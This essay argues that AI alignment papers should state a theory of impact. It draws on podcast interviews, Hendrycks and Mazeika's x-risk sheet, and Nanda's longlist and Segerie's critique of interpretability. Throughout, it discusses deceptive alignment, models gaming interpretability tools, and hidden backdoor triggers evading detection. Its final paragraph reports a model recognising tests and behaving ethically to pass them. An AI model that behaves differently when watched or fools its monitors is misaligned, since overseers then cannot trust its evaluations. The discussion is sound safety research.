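# Requiring a Theory of Impact for Each Alignment Paper

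## What Filan asks, and what counts as an answer

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of an event that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's future potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but it would also count if people survived and permanently lost the power to shape their own affairs. Some researchers think AI could cause such an event, for instance if systems much more capable than people pursued goals nobody meant to give them. Some also think it could happen soon. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could arrive within a year if nothing slows progress. He also thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control it.

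Research that might reduce existential risk from AI often looks unrelated to it. One paper explains how a tiny network picks the largest of four numbers. Another proposes a new way to recover the order of events from statistics. A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps from research like this to a good outcome, in this case a lower existential risk.

Daniel Filan asks researchers for that chain on AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, which he launched in December 2020 while he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. According to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021), in each episode Filan interviews a paper's author and discusses how the paper might reduce existential risk. By August 2026 the podcast had reached episode 50, a conversation with Eli Lifland about the forecast *AI 2027*. On the podcast's website, Filan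 says he hopes that he and his listeners will get a sense of why the researcher did the work and "how it might reduce the risk" of AI causing an existential catastrophe. The website now describes the conversations as being about research, while Filan's earlier wording was "papers".

According to METR's page *Daniel Filan*, Filan finished his doctorate in 2024 and was a senior research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. He now works on risk assessment at METR, which measures what AI systems can do and what dangers follow. For example, METR (2026) is an external review of a company's written argument about risk, in this case the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research and development. On the podcast, Filan examines a researcher's argument about a paper in a similar but gentler way.

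### The questions to Neel Nanda

Filan's interview with Neel Nanda in episode 19, from February 2023, is an example of how the question is asked. Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic and was about to join DeepMind. Interpretability is research that explains what an AI model does by studying its internals. Nanda's branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the algorithms that a model has learned. He compared this to working back from a compiled program to its source code. Training produces a large set of numbers that does a job well, but no programmer wrote down how it does so.

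Once they had a definition, Filan asked, "why do you do it? What's the point?" Nanda said first that the work is fun, which carries quite a lot of weight for him. His safety reason was that he expects programs to match or exceed human intelligence, and expects people to have trouble telling whether such a program behaves well because it is aligned with their intentions or because it has learned to deceive them or exploit flaws in its training. In one form of this problem, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training and testing while having other goals. Examining the model's internal reasoning might reveal deception that tests of its behaviour could miss.

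That is a reason for the field to exist, and Filan wanted to know which version of it Nanda believed. In one version, somebody trains a model and uses interpretability tools to find out whether it is safe to release. In the other, interpretability builds a general science of deep learning. Researchers learn, for example, that certain structures (Filan called them "squeebles") always form in neural networks, and this knowledge becomes useful later in some way that nobody can yet name. The first version fits choosing what to work on by back-chaining, which means reasoning backwards from a desired end state, such as a reliable test for deception. The second fits forward-chaining, which means following what gives useful feedback now, without a fixed end use.

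Nanda was wary of the general science of deep learning as a way to reduce x-risk, and found checking a particular model somewhat more compelling. He wasn't sure that a better science of deep learning would help on balance, and would not have been surprised if it did harm, though he also warned against making basic research too goal-directed. He then graded the checking story by difficulty. A search of one system for signs of misalignment would be reasonably useful even if it took a large team two years, and a verdict on deception within a day would be more useful. He placed two things further up the scale: automatic checks that alignment researchers could run on their own techniques, and measurements that developers could build into training. A tool that exposed a subtly deceptive early system might also persuade other labs to take more care. This is a diffuse effect, an indirect contribution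 to safety such as better safety culture or cheaper safety features. The grading makes his answer easier to argue with, because a sceptic can ask how far up the scale the field is likely to get.

Filan next asked about harm. If ordinary progress in AI is the danger, papers that explain how deep learning works might speed AI up more than they help make it safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), call it a capabilities externality when safety research has the side effect of making AI systems more capable in general. Nanda said this was by far his strongest guess at how his work could turn out net negative. His worrying example was a paper he had worked on at Anthropic about induction heads, circuits that help a language model use material from much earlier in a text. A later paper on a rival to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models,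 compared its design with induction heads at some length. Nanda thought induction heads might have inspired the new design, though he did not know whether it was any good.

Nanda's rule of thumb for publishing followed from this. He was very concerned about work tied closely to improving the largest models, such as finding and fixing their faults, and more relaxed about work on small models, single circuits and general methods. Filan challenged him with the precedent of scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, data and computing power. Filan thought that safety-minded people at OpenAI had done much of the early work and that the wider world had mostly used it to train better models. Nanda agreed that scaling laws had plausibly done net harm, but he weakly resisted the analogy because scaling laws help a company forecast, while interpretability helps it understand.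 He also conceded that the comparison was hard to make fairly, since he knew what scaling laws had led to but did not yet know the key results of mechanistic interpretability.

Filan asked whether findings on small models would hold for larger ones. A small model gives researchers a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a later safety goal, but the proxy is of little use if the larger model works differently. Nanda called this an empirical question with little data. His main evidence was again induction heads, which he and his colleagues had found in two-layer models and then in every transformer they looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion at the time. One circuit is weak evidence for a general rule, and finding a circuit for long-range patterns in a bigger model does not show that anyone could find deception there.

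Nearly everything in these answers concerns mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Nanda had come to discuss three papers, but only the one on induction heads is used in the argument in this opening part, once as evidence that findings carry over to larger models and once as work that might help people build more capable ones.

### Answers about a single piece of work

The interview with Jason Gross comes closer to a theory of impact for one paper. In episode 40 (2025), he and Filan discuss *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, of which Gross is the lead author. The paper proves lower bounds on how often a very small transformer correctly picks the largest of several numbers. Running the model on every possible input would also prove this, but that takes about a minute for four numbers and would take roughly as long as training GPT-4 for twenty. Someone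 who understands the network's algorithm can write a much shorter proof, so the proof's length and the tightness of its bound together measure how good the understanding is.

Filan asked whether the real purpose of the proofs was to serve as a benchmark for interpretability, or whether Gross wanted proofs about neural networks for their own sake and was using interpretability to get them. Gross replied that the project began with the wish for proofs and "sort of morphed" into the benchmark. Proofs about large models are very hard to get, but the benchmark has already led to some advice, for example that the non-linear parts of a network seem the hardest to compress and so need the most attention.

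Filan then suggested that proofs matter because a model might behave terribly on a few inputs that random testing would miss. Gross agreed and added that if a powerful AI system does the interpreting, people need to give it a target that it cannot cheat, such as a short proof with a tight bound. Filan objected that someone who fears rare disasters would not care much about overall accuracy. Gross answered that the same proof strategy works for any weighting of the inputs, including one that counts the dangerous cases heavily, though the bounds might be much worse. He had also identified the step that does not work yet, so critics of this theory of impact have a specific point to challenge. Small bits of noise inside a network more or less cancel out, but proving that they do so even in the worst case takes a lot of computation.

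Theoretical work is further from practical use. Caspar Oesterheld studies program equilibrium, the game theory of players that are computer programs and can read each other's source code. In episode 49 (2026), Filan asked him, "Why does it matter?" Oesterheld called it a fairly literal model of how people may deal with each other once they delegate decisions to AI systems. For example, someone who uses an AI system to manage charitable donations could publish its code for others to read, which would allow cooperation. He thought game theorists had neglected the subject because humans have no source code to show. Filan found this surprising, since programs already trade shares and bid for advertising space. Oesterheld replied that traders are in a roughly zero-sum contest and keep their code secret, while in an auction usually only the auctioneer's rules are open.

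This defends the claim that the topic is neglected, but it also narrows the theory of impact to cases where both sides are willing to show their code. Oesterheld's answer to Filan's question also stops at cooperation, without explaining how a failure of cooperation between AI systems would lead to an existential catastrophe.

Filan put the question most directly in episode 9 (2021), when he asked Scott Garrabrant how, if at all, he saw his work on finite factored sets helping to reduce existential risk from AI. Finite factored sets are a mathematical framework for inferring, from statistical data, which variables are basic and which come earlier in time. Garrabrant said that much of the benefit would come from becoming less confused about embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. He went back and forth on whether becoming less confused about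 it was useful at all.

When Filan asked for an example, Garrabrant offered myopia, the idea of a system that optimises locally and does not look far ahead. He thought this idea needed a better notion of time. Building a system that optimises for the next ten seconds of physical time was not a simple solution, he said, because nobody can in general look at a system and work out whether it is doing that. He also admitted that the thought he had been remembering was not really about time.

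When pressed, Garrabrant gave a better answer. His strongest case was that his framework is also a theory of how to find good concepts. Suppose a thing has a number, zero or one, and a colour, blue or green, and the two are independent. Call it "grue" if it is a green zero or a blue one. Somebody who thinks in terms of number and grueness sees an odd connection between them, and the framework gives a statistical reason to treat colour as basic and grueness as derived. Perhaps single neurons are like grue, the wrong units for describing a network. Filan observed that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the concepts a system actually uses. Garrabrant did not expect his mathematics to apply directly, and he said he had stumbled into this use and that it was not his main motivation.

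So the most concrete theory of impact in that exchange came after the work. It may still be correct, but it cannot have been the reason for choosing the project.

### Having a theory and printing one

A norm about theories of impact could be more or less demanding. A modest version requires only that someone can explain how a field such as interpretability could lower existential risk. Nanda has published a long list of ways interpretability could do this. A more demanding version requires such an explanation for each paper. The field's theory does not automatically cover every paper in it, because interpretability might one day catch a deceptive model while a particular paper on a toy network contributes nothing to the tool that catches it. The most demanding version requires each paper to state its theory of impact, so an author who has a good theory but leaves it out would not satisfy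 the norm.

Filan asks about the link between particular work and risk, but he asks researchers in conversation. His statement of purpose describes what he hopes the conversation will bring out, and his question to Garrabrant allowed for the answer that the work does not reduce the risk at all. Neither is a requirement for what authors put in their papers. Hendrycks and Mazeika go further with the x-risk sheet, a 15-item questionnaire on how a paper affects existential risk, which authors can attach to the paper.

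In August 2022, commenters discussed whether authors owe readers such an explanation under Thomas and Eli's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. The post, an overview of research groups, had taken about 75 hours to write. One commenter listed academic groups and recommended their published papers. This commenter allowed that the papers probably lacked a full account of their bearing on x-risk, but thought AI safety people should be able to read between the lines. Another reader disagreed, having just spent about two hours on academic papers and websites and found the motivation hard to work out, even though the work was quick to summarise.

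Another commenter argued that safety authors should have to explain why anyone should care about their papers, as authors do in academic machine learning. A single paper might bear on x-risk in several ways, and the real motive is often a mixture of an interesting technical problem, a student's tastes and some thoughts about safety, which an outsider cannot easily disentangle. This seems the better argument, if only because the author can write down in a few minutes what that reader spent two hours on. But the commenter did not insist that the explanation appear in the paper, and was content with a separate blog post where including it would be difficult.

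The exchange also conflated why the author did the work with what effect the work will have. One participant argued that some research with no x-risk motive is more relevant than research that has one, and that the community should judge technical content instead of motives. Another suspected that authors are often deluded about the promise of their own research, and so valued an outsider's assessment. On that view, a printed theory of impact saves readers some guessing, but someone other than the author still has to check it.

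## How to write a theory of impact for one paper

A theory of impact for one paper needs separate steps that someone else can check. An author can usually write one in about a page by working in this order:

1. State the result: what the experiment or proof showed, and on which models.
2. Name the hazard, meaning the particular way an AI system could bring about an existential catastrophe.
3. List the steps between the result and a lower chance of that catastrophe.
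4. Say who must act at each step.
5. Find the weakest step.
6. State how the work could backfire.
7. Say what would change the author's mind.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), for example, looks for contradictions among a model's answers, which people can spot even when they cannot tell which answer is right. In one test, a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions. The relevant hazard is a system that deceives less capable evaluators. For the paper to lower that risk, other researchers would have to extend the checks to questions on which a system has some reason to mislead. A deceptive system would have to contradict itself more than an honest one does. A developer would also have to run the checks before releasing a system and withhold any system that failed them.

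Inferring deception from contradictions is probably the weakest step, since a capable deceptive system may keep its answers consistent while an honest one makes careless mistakes. The work could backfire if a developer trained a system until it passed, because that might remove the contradictions and leave the deception. Confidence in the work should fall if a model built to deceive passed as often as an honest one.

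The authors' own account is shorter and claims less. They wrote that any reduction in x-risk would come from detecting unsafe systems, and that they "explicitly refuse to endorse any design choices". They allowed that training systems to pass the checks might make them safer, but left that to future work.

### Choosing a route

Interpretability researchers can start from an existing theory of impact. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 arguments Neel Nanda had heard for how mechanistic interpretability will reduce x-risk. He wrote it in one to three hours and warned that some of the arguments overlap.

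Number 1 is that interpretability speeds up other alignment research. When a model gives a misaligned answer, researchers can look inside it to find out why, which tells them more than the answer alone. Number 3 is auditing, in which a developer examines a finished model and releases it only if confident that it is safe. Number 4, auditing for deception, is less demanding. Nanda thought that looking at random bits of a model might plausibly be enough, and he saw this as the route to take if interpretability turns out to be harder than he hopes. Under number 9, developers put an interpretability tool into the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, so that training pushes the model towards aligned reasoning. Number 15, microscope AI, avoids deploying AI agents at all. People train a system to do a complex task, work out how it does it, and then do the task themselves.

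These routes need different people to act. Auditing depends on a developer being willing to hold back a finished product, and microscope AI depends on developers being willing to give up using the system directly, which seems a lot to ask of a company racing its competitors. An author who has found a circuit in a small model should therefore pick the route before writing the steps. Nanda gave induction heads as an example under number 2, better prediction of future systems, because they showed that models may gain abilities suddenly during training. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has criticised most of the list, later disputed that example. Number 14, "do we even need a theory of impact?", is no use for a single paper because it has no steps.

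Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate each argument out of ten. Speeding up alignment research came first, followed by auditing for deception, auditing, finding evidence for or against theories of how AI could go wrong, and informed oversight, which means checking for alignment at every stage of a recursive training scheme. Auditing a finished model was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments. Putting tools into the loss function came thirteenth, microscope AI seventeenth, and helping developers trust one another last. Nanda called the scores "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and told readers not to take them seriously or expect the participants to stand by them.

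Readers who look up the ranking may need to check the numbering, because Nanda gave the ranking only as a string of numbers. Two arguments about coordination belong under number 6, but some copies of the longlist number them as separate entries, which shifts the later numbers. There, the argument Nanda ranked fifth can look like coordinating a slowdown of the field, when it is informed oversight.

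Looking back on the post, Nanda said he went back and forth on how much it helps to think about theories of impact day to day, compared with just doing good science. He preferred having several in mind to working backward carefully from one fragile theory. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team later moved from ambitious reverse engineering to proxy tasks. An author can follow his advice and still justify a paper, but each theory then needs its own specific chain of steps from the paper to its impact, because several vague theories don't substitute for a specific one.

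The longlist also inspired an exercise at a 2023 alignment workshop for AI researchers, which its organiser wrote up as *Impact stories for model internals*. Participants chose the stories they found most exciting from a list (the written version has 11) and, for a couple of them, discussed what success would look like and how the story might fail. The write-up also gives three questions to ask about any story: how much people need to understand the model, how complete the explanation has to be, and whether the application needs the model's internals or some other method would do.

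The question about completeness is especially useful because the answer depends on what the author hopes to find. A fairly hacky method is useful if it finds a dangerous capability, but finding nothing means little unless the search was extremely thorough. So an author who claims that a tool could find problems needs much weaker evidence than one who claims that it could show a model to be safe, and the theory of impact should say which claim it relies on.

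Asking whether the work needs model internals can quickly rule out a theory of impact. For example, someone worried that a model can manipulate people could fine-tune it to be manipulative and measure how well it does, without using interpretability. The organiser thought internals might still help when a model is trying to hide something.

The attendees were most excited about auditing, unlearning (removing knowledge or abilities from a model), eliciting knowledge that a model has but does not report, noticing when a model reaches an answer by an unusual internal mechanism, and general scientific understanding. They chose to attend the session, so this is weak evidence about what the field prefers. The organiser was surprised by how much their reasons varied.

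### Comparing two routes

Nanda's discussion group disagreed about when to use an interpretability tool. Nanda favoured auditing a finished model. He reasoned that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside, so even a sophisticated deceiver might not know how to hide them. He doubted that the tool would keep working if used in training, where optimisation pressure would tend to break it. Others preferred to use the tool during training. They said a sophisticated deceptive model could game it, but training might have to produce an unsophisticated one first, which the tool could catch.

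Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, also preferred to use the tools in training, for a different reason. In a comment on the longlist, he said that auditing "does not have a great story for wins". If the model is fine, it would have been fine without the audit. If it is dangerous, the developer holds it back and somebody else builds a similar one. An audit could still help by persuading people of the risk, but only if they were uncertain about it, the audit produces evidence that convinces most of them, and the resulting delay changes the outcome. Using the tool in training requires only that the model would otherwise have become deceptive and that the tool gets rid of the deception.

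Shah gave no figures, but some made-up ones show how the comparison works. Each figure is the chance that a condition holds if all the earlier conditions hold.

- Auditing, through persuasion: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Using the tool in training: 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06

An audit can't reveal deception that isn't there, so the 0.3 for convincing evidence already includes the chance that the model is deceptive. On these numbers, the tool does twice as much good in training as in auditing. But if Nanda is right about optimisation pressure, and the chance that the tool really removes the deception is 0.05 instead of 0.15, the training route falls to 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. That is less than auditing, although training still has fewer steps. Shah himself had made the general point that the number of conditions is not all that matters, because each one also needs a probability.

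Leaving out a route to impact can matter as much as getting a number wrong. In March 2023, about a year after his comment, Shah added that the comment had undersold auditing. If rivals know that a developer audits its models deeply, they worry less that it will release something risky, and so may be less likely to race to beat it. He thought such effects seemed important but had no strong opinion on how they would turn out. This route also avoids his first objection, because an audit that finds nothing wrong can still reassure a rival.

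If the chance that rivals believe the audits is 0.2, and the chance that their slowing down then averts a catastrophe is also 0.2, this route contributes 0.04. Adding the 0.03 from persuasion gives auditing at most 0.07 (less if the two routes overlap), slightly more than the original 0.06 for training. These estimates are too rough for the second decimal place to be meaningful. The arithmetic is useful because it shows which estimate two people need to argue about, which here is mostly whether a tool still works after a model is trained against it.

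Another commenter pointed out that Shah's version leaves out a step. A failed audit directly helps a developer only if the developer understands what went wrong and can fix it, since retraining by the same methods will probably produce the same fault. An author who has to say who does what at each step would be more likely to notice the missing one.

### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* includes a standard form, the x-risk sheet, in an appendix. Seven of its 15 items take written answers, and the other eight are boxes to tick. The first item is an overview of how the work is meant to reduce x-risk. The guidance for this item suggests that authors anticipate objections or say what would change their minds.

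Under direct effects, the author then lists the hazards or failures that the work itself addresses, such as deceptive alignment or weaponised AI. A separate item covers diffuse effects, because Hendrycks and Mazeika think it simplistic to demand a direct link from every paper. Under "What's at Stake?", the author describes a future scenario in which the research could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life or, if there isn't one, a scenario in which it could be highly beneficial.

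The tick-boxes mostly record reasons for doubt. An author ticks the fragility box if the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, have not been shown on state-of-the-art tasks or models, or depend heavily on hyperparameters. The competitive pressure box applies if an approach greatly reduces general capabilities or economic usefulness. Developers probably won't adopt such an approach unless regulations require it.

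Six items cover the balance between safety and capabilities. The author explains how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and names one way it could speed up capabilities or bring x-risks closer. For experimental work, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both the safety goal and something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. They add that no single answer on the sheet settles whether a paper is relevant to x-risk. The sheet has no item on who must act or which step is weakest, so an author has to cover these in the overview or in the space for other remarks at the end.

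Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes a network more robust by training it on small, worst-case changes to its inputs. They argue by analogy. A future AI system might pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a powerful system would exploit any flaw in the proxy, much as an attacker looks for altered images that fool a classifier. Methods that make classifiers hard to fool might therefore make proxies hard to game. They admit that the paper's measure of a small change may not be relevant to proxies, but say the method could still apply with a suitable measure. This is the weakest step in the argument, and they don't say who would find such a measure or how.

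They list cheaper safety features, monitoring tools that are harder to attack, and a better safety culture as diffuse effects, since the paper gave the field a metric to work on. The paper does well on the balance with capabilities because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires considerably more compute. They tick the box for competitive pressure for the same reason. They note that most image classifiers in real use don't use adversarial training, though research to reduce these drawbacks may change that.

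Hendrycks and Mazeika's decision to leave two of the capabilities boxes empty is questionable. They mention other researchers' finding that adversarial training can improve language models, but leave the boxes empty partly because that was not part of this paper. Applying the method to the goals of advanced AI was not part of the paper either, yet the safety case depends on it. If an author counts later uses of a method as benefits, later uses that speed up capabilities belong in the account too.

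At least eight other papers have included the sheet or a version of its questions. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) did so in the month the sheet came out, and argued that better forecasts could help political leaders handle the turbulence AI creates. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from people who know different things, followed in November. Three of the others are *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), which claims a mainly diffuse effect; the 2023 paper on consistency checks; and *SuperHF* (2023), on a way of training language models on human preferences. *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering concepts inside a model, makes the bolder claim that "we now have traction on deceptive alignment". The other two are *HarmBench* (2024), which tests how well models refuse harmful requests, and *The WMDP Benchmark*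 (2024), which measures a model's hazardous knowledge and tests methods for removing it.

The answers in *The WMDP Benchmark* show how loosely authors can use the categories. The paper lists a higher barrier for malicious actors as a direct effect and a lower risk of cyberattacks by low-skilled malicious actors as a diffuse one, but it is hard to see why the second effect is less direct than the first.

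That paper, from March 2024, is the latest of the eight. The practice seems to have faded since then, although a sheet at the back of an appendix is easy to miss. It may never have spread far, since Hendrycks co-authored four of the eight papers, including both from 2024. A 2022 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also encouraged the practice by offering $50,000 in awards to researchers who adequately explained how their work relates to x-risk.

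### A short answer for a recent result

Researchers can explain a paper's theory of impact without filling in a form. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but not on separate audits.

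The hazard is a model that behaves well in the situations its developers thought of and badly in others, when it has enough power to do permanent damage. For this result to lower that risk, Anthropic would have to show that the method works on much more capable models. The good behaviour would have to carry over to situations unlike any in training, including ones where the model has a real chance to take control. Other developers, or at least those building the most powerful systems, would also have to adopt the method.

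Generalisation to new situations is the weak step. The separate audits are some evidence for it, but fictional dilemmas and audits of older models are very different from a powerful system with a real opportunity to do harm. The experiments also show that a score can mislead, since direct training improved the test result but not the audit results. The work could backfire in the same way if good scores led a developer to trust a model that had changed only in the situations tested. The authors should change their minds if a newer model, trained on the reasons for good behaviour, misbehaved in long and realistic tasks about as often as a model without that training.

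## How to test a theory of impact: Segerie's critique of interpretability

A theory of impact can have clear, separate steps and still be wrong. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that most theories of impact for interpretability are wrong. He taught AI safety courses, later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, and thought he had sent too many students into interpretability. His post began as a reply to Nanda's longlist and grew into a critique of interpretability as a way of reducing x-risk from large models such as GPT-4. He makes some claims without supporting them, but the post contains six tests, most of which also apply to a single paper.

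### Would another method do the job?

Segerie's broadest objection was that, whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". A theory of impact can be tested against this objection by naming the strongest alternative to interpretability and asking which of the two a sensible person would use. His main example was deception, which he took to be the main motive for interpretability research. Someone who suspects a model of deception could check its answers for consistency, search for inputs that make it misbehave, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They could also train a small model to deceive and study how that happens. Segerie thought that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a GPT-like model, the discovery would be far more likely to have come from ordinary prompting than from interpretability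 alone.

Comparing prompting with interpretability is only fair if both are used for the same purpose. Prompting can reveal that a model is lying, but it can't rule out deception, which a thorough search of the model's internals might one day do.

Segerie also checked whether the discovery credited to interpretability had come from it. He disputed Nanda's example of induction heads because researchers had seen the sudden gain in ability without looking inside the model. They measured the model's error throughout training and tested whether it could copy random strings of text, which it could not do at first and later could. Interpretability research added the finding that this change coincided with the appearance of induction heads. Researchers also observed grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts to generalise, before they explained it.

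He seems right about the order of events, though an explanation can be valuable even if it comes second. An author who claims that interpretability helps with prediction should be able to name something that researchers learned from the model's internals before they saw it in the model's behaviour.

### How far away is the goal, and what is it?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had described eight levels of interpretability technology. Segerie put the field at level 2, with negative results already at level 4, and said that only levels 7 and 8 would help against deception.

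Two of Segerie's examples show how much work even small results took. In GPT-2 small, researchers traced the circuit that makes the model complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". He estimated that explaining the circuit and the method properly would take a three-hour video, and the explanation still leaves out why those two names were the candidates. Another group tested its account of induction heads in a two-layer model. After four refinements, the account recovered 86% of the model's performance, as measured by its loss.

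One commenter estimated that fully explaining a model with a trillion parameters would probably take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, even if human concepts made the explanation a thousand times shorter than the model. The commenter said researchers would also have to explain almost any part chosen at random, while existing explanations covered carefully selected parts and did badly even on those.

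Distance from the goal is a weak objection on its own, because research is meant to reduce it. Another commenter, who was considering interpretability work, read the post to see if it would dissuade him. It mostly didn't, because people can respond to unimpressive work by doing better work. The objection is much stronger if there is a deadline, and Segerie thought existential risks from AI could arrive soon. A theory of impact that depends on a better tool should therefore include a rough date by which the tool must be ready.

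Segerie also made an argument that more time would not answer. He quoted Hubinger's point that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception when someone examines it, just as a factory cleaning robot need not be planning for a jungle. The model may behave well simply because that is a good general strategy while someone is watching, in which case no tool, however good, would find a plan to deceive.

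Segerie also asked whether researchers had defined the end state they were working towards. One candidate is enumerative safety, listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones. A feature is roughly a concept that the network represents, although he complained that nobody had defined the term properly. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or just that it can recognise a dangerous object. Abilities such as hacking also combine many parts that are harmless on their own. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, probably includes knowing the date, and removing that knowledge would make the model less useful.

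Listing the features is difficult too. Networks appear to spread features over combinations of neurons, which lets them store more features than they have neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Checking neurons one at a time is therefore not enough, and Segerie thought that checking every combination was computationally hopeless.

Segerie was less critical of the idea of finding a model's goal and replacing it with a better one, because it doesn't require understanding the whole model. This suggests a useful check on a single paper, which is to ask what new knowledge or ability someone would gain if its technique worked perfectly.

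### Harm and opportunity cost

Segerie argued that anyone listing theories of impact should explain why the benefits outweigh the harms, not just list the benefits. He was mainly worried about two harms.

Interpretability can create false confidence. Segerie remembered spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and coming away convinced that he understood far more than he did. Popular methods can mislead researchers in the same way. Some highlight the pixels that an image classifier supposedly relies on, but later checks found that most of these were generally misleading.

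The other is capabilities externalities. Segerie's example was the logit lens, a way of reading a model's predictions from its middle layers. Other researchers had used a very similar method to make models run faster. But they didn't cite the logit lens, so this is only weak evidence that interpretability research caused the speed-up.

Even harmless work takes people away from other work, and Segerie thought too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects at the end of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons.

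The organiser of that round of ARENA objected to this use of the project figures. The projects were meant to teach engineering and group work and did not have to be about safety. Participants had spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers, so it was a natural choice of subject. During the programme, some came to think better of mechanistic interpretability and others worse, while their opinions of technical safety research as a whole mostly improved. This is a good answer about ARENA, but it doesn't explain the hackathon figure. Even Richard Ngo, who rejected Segerie's whole style of reasoning, agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

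Segerie wanted more people to work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, technical problems in regulation, persuasive demonstrations of AI failures, and public communication. He supported these alternatives much less well than his critique of interpretability, and he did not run the six tests on them, although the tests apply there too. He wrote that two educational YouTube channels had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined, but he estimated neither effect. He later said he would need numbers to settle the comparison.

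### The replies from Shah and Hubinger

Segerie asked DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what their interpretability work would achieve. Rohin Shah, speaking for himself rather than DeepMind, replied that he saw the work as a bet on "creating new affordances", meaning new things that alignment researchers can do with a model and build techniques on.

For example, researchers might be able to check which topics a model is considering as it answers. In a debate between two AI systems, each could then criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments, although Shah was unsure how much this would add to cross-examination. Interpretability might also identify which considerations determine a model's decision, which would help people design inputs to test it. After an AI system did something alarming, interpretability might show whether the cause was deception, a badly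 specified goal or an ordinary mistake.

Shah thought it very hard to predict which new abilities years of work would produce, so he did not try to reason back from these uses to particular projects. But he favoured trying interpretability on practical tasks, because researchers who have misunderstood a model will fail at them. This theory of impact is looser than the one Segerie wanted, but it still lets researchers find out when they are wrong.

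Segerie had warned that interpretability could advance capabilities, and that training against an interpretability tool teaches a system to fool it. Shah said that both objections seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models. If so, they can't show that interpretability is a worse choice than another such technique. Segerie largely accepted that his critique extended to other alignment work, saying he thought most of it mattered less than governance and that he had picked interpretability as a comparatively narrow target.

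Hubinger complained that Segerie had quoted him selectively. He thought detecting deception with interpretability was very hard, but that the alternatives were even harder. Studying deception in a small model doesn't by itself show how to discourage it in a large one, and a deceptive model doesn't have to spell out its deception readably in its chain of thought. Hubinger also proposed a theory of impact that Segerie had left out, that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability. This could matter a great deal if evaluations became the main tool of AI governance.

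### How the disputed theories have fared

Segerie reviewed his own post around the end of 2024 and gave a rough confidence for each claim. He was more than 90% sure he had been right about prediction and reverse engineering. He thought the circuit for "Mary" and "John" was still roughly the most interesting one found in a language model.

He had become less sure about listing features, mainly because sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. These tools break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. But the features accounted for only about 65% of the variation in that activity, so a model rebuilt from them would perform very poorly. Sparse autoencoders could also miss hidden behaviour. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger, and researchers never include that trigger in the sparse autoencoder's training data,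 the autoencoder may never produce a feature for the misbehaviour.

Nanda also gave up on the most ambitious goal. In his May 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he wrote that it seemed incredibly hard to prove that a model contains no deception, because researchers might have missed it, and it was unclear whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%. He still wanted interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. The introduction to his September interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Nanda's main reservation was that he could not predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve, for instance by inspecting every feature of a sparse autoencoder in detail.

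In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained why it had turned to proxy tasks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The team said that ambitious reverse engineering had made disappointing progress, and that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters, in which large models act over many steps and reason at length. It did not call for others to stop ambitious reverse engineering, but thought that an additional researcher would probably do more good by testing ideas on safety-relevant tasks. So Segerie has been right so far about complete reverse engineering, and Nanda, whose list he attacked, now largely agrees.

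The evidence for his claim that other methods work better is more mixed, and the best evidence against it also comes from that post. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers at Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference, called a steering vector, from its activity during the tests. Measured misalignment rose to about 8%.

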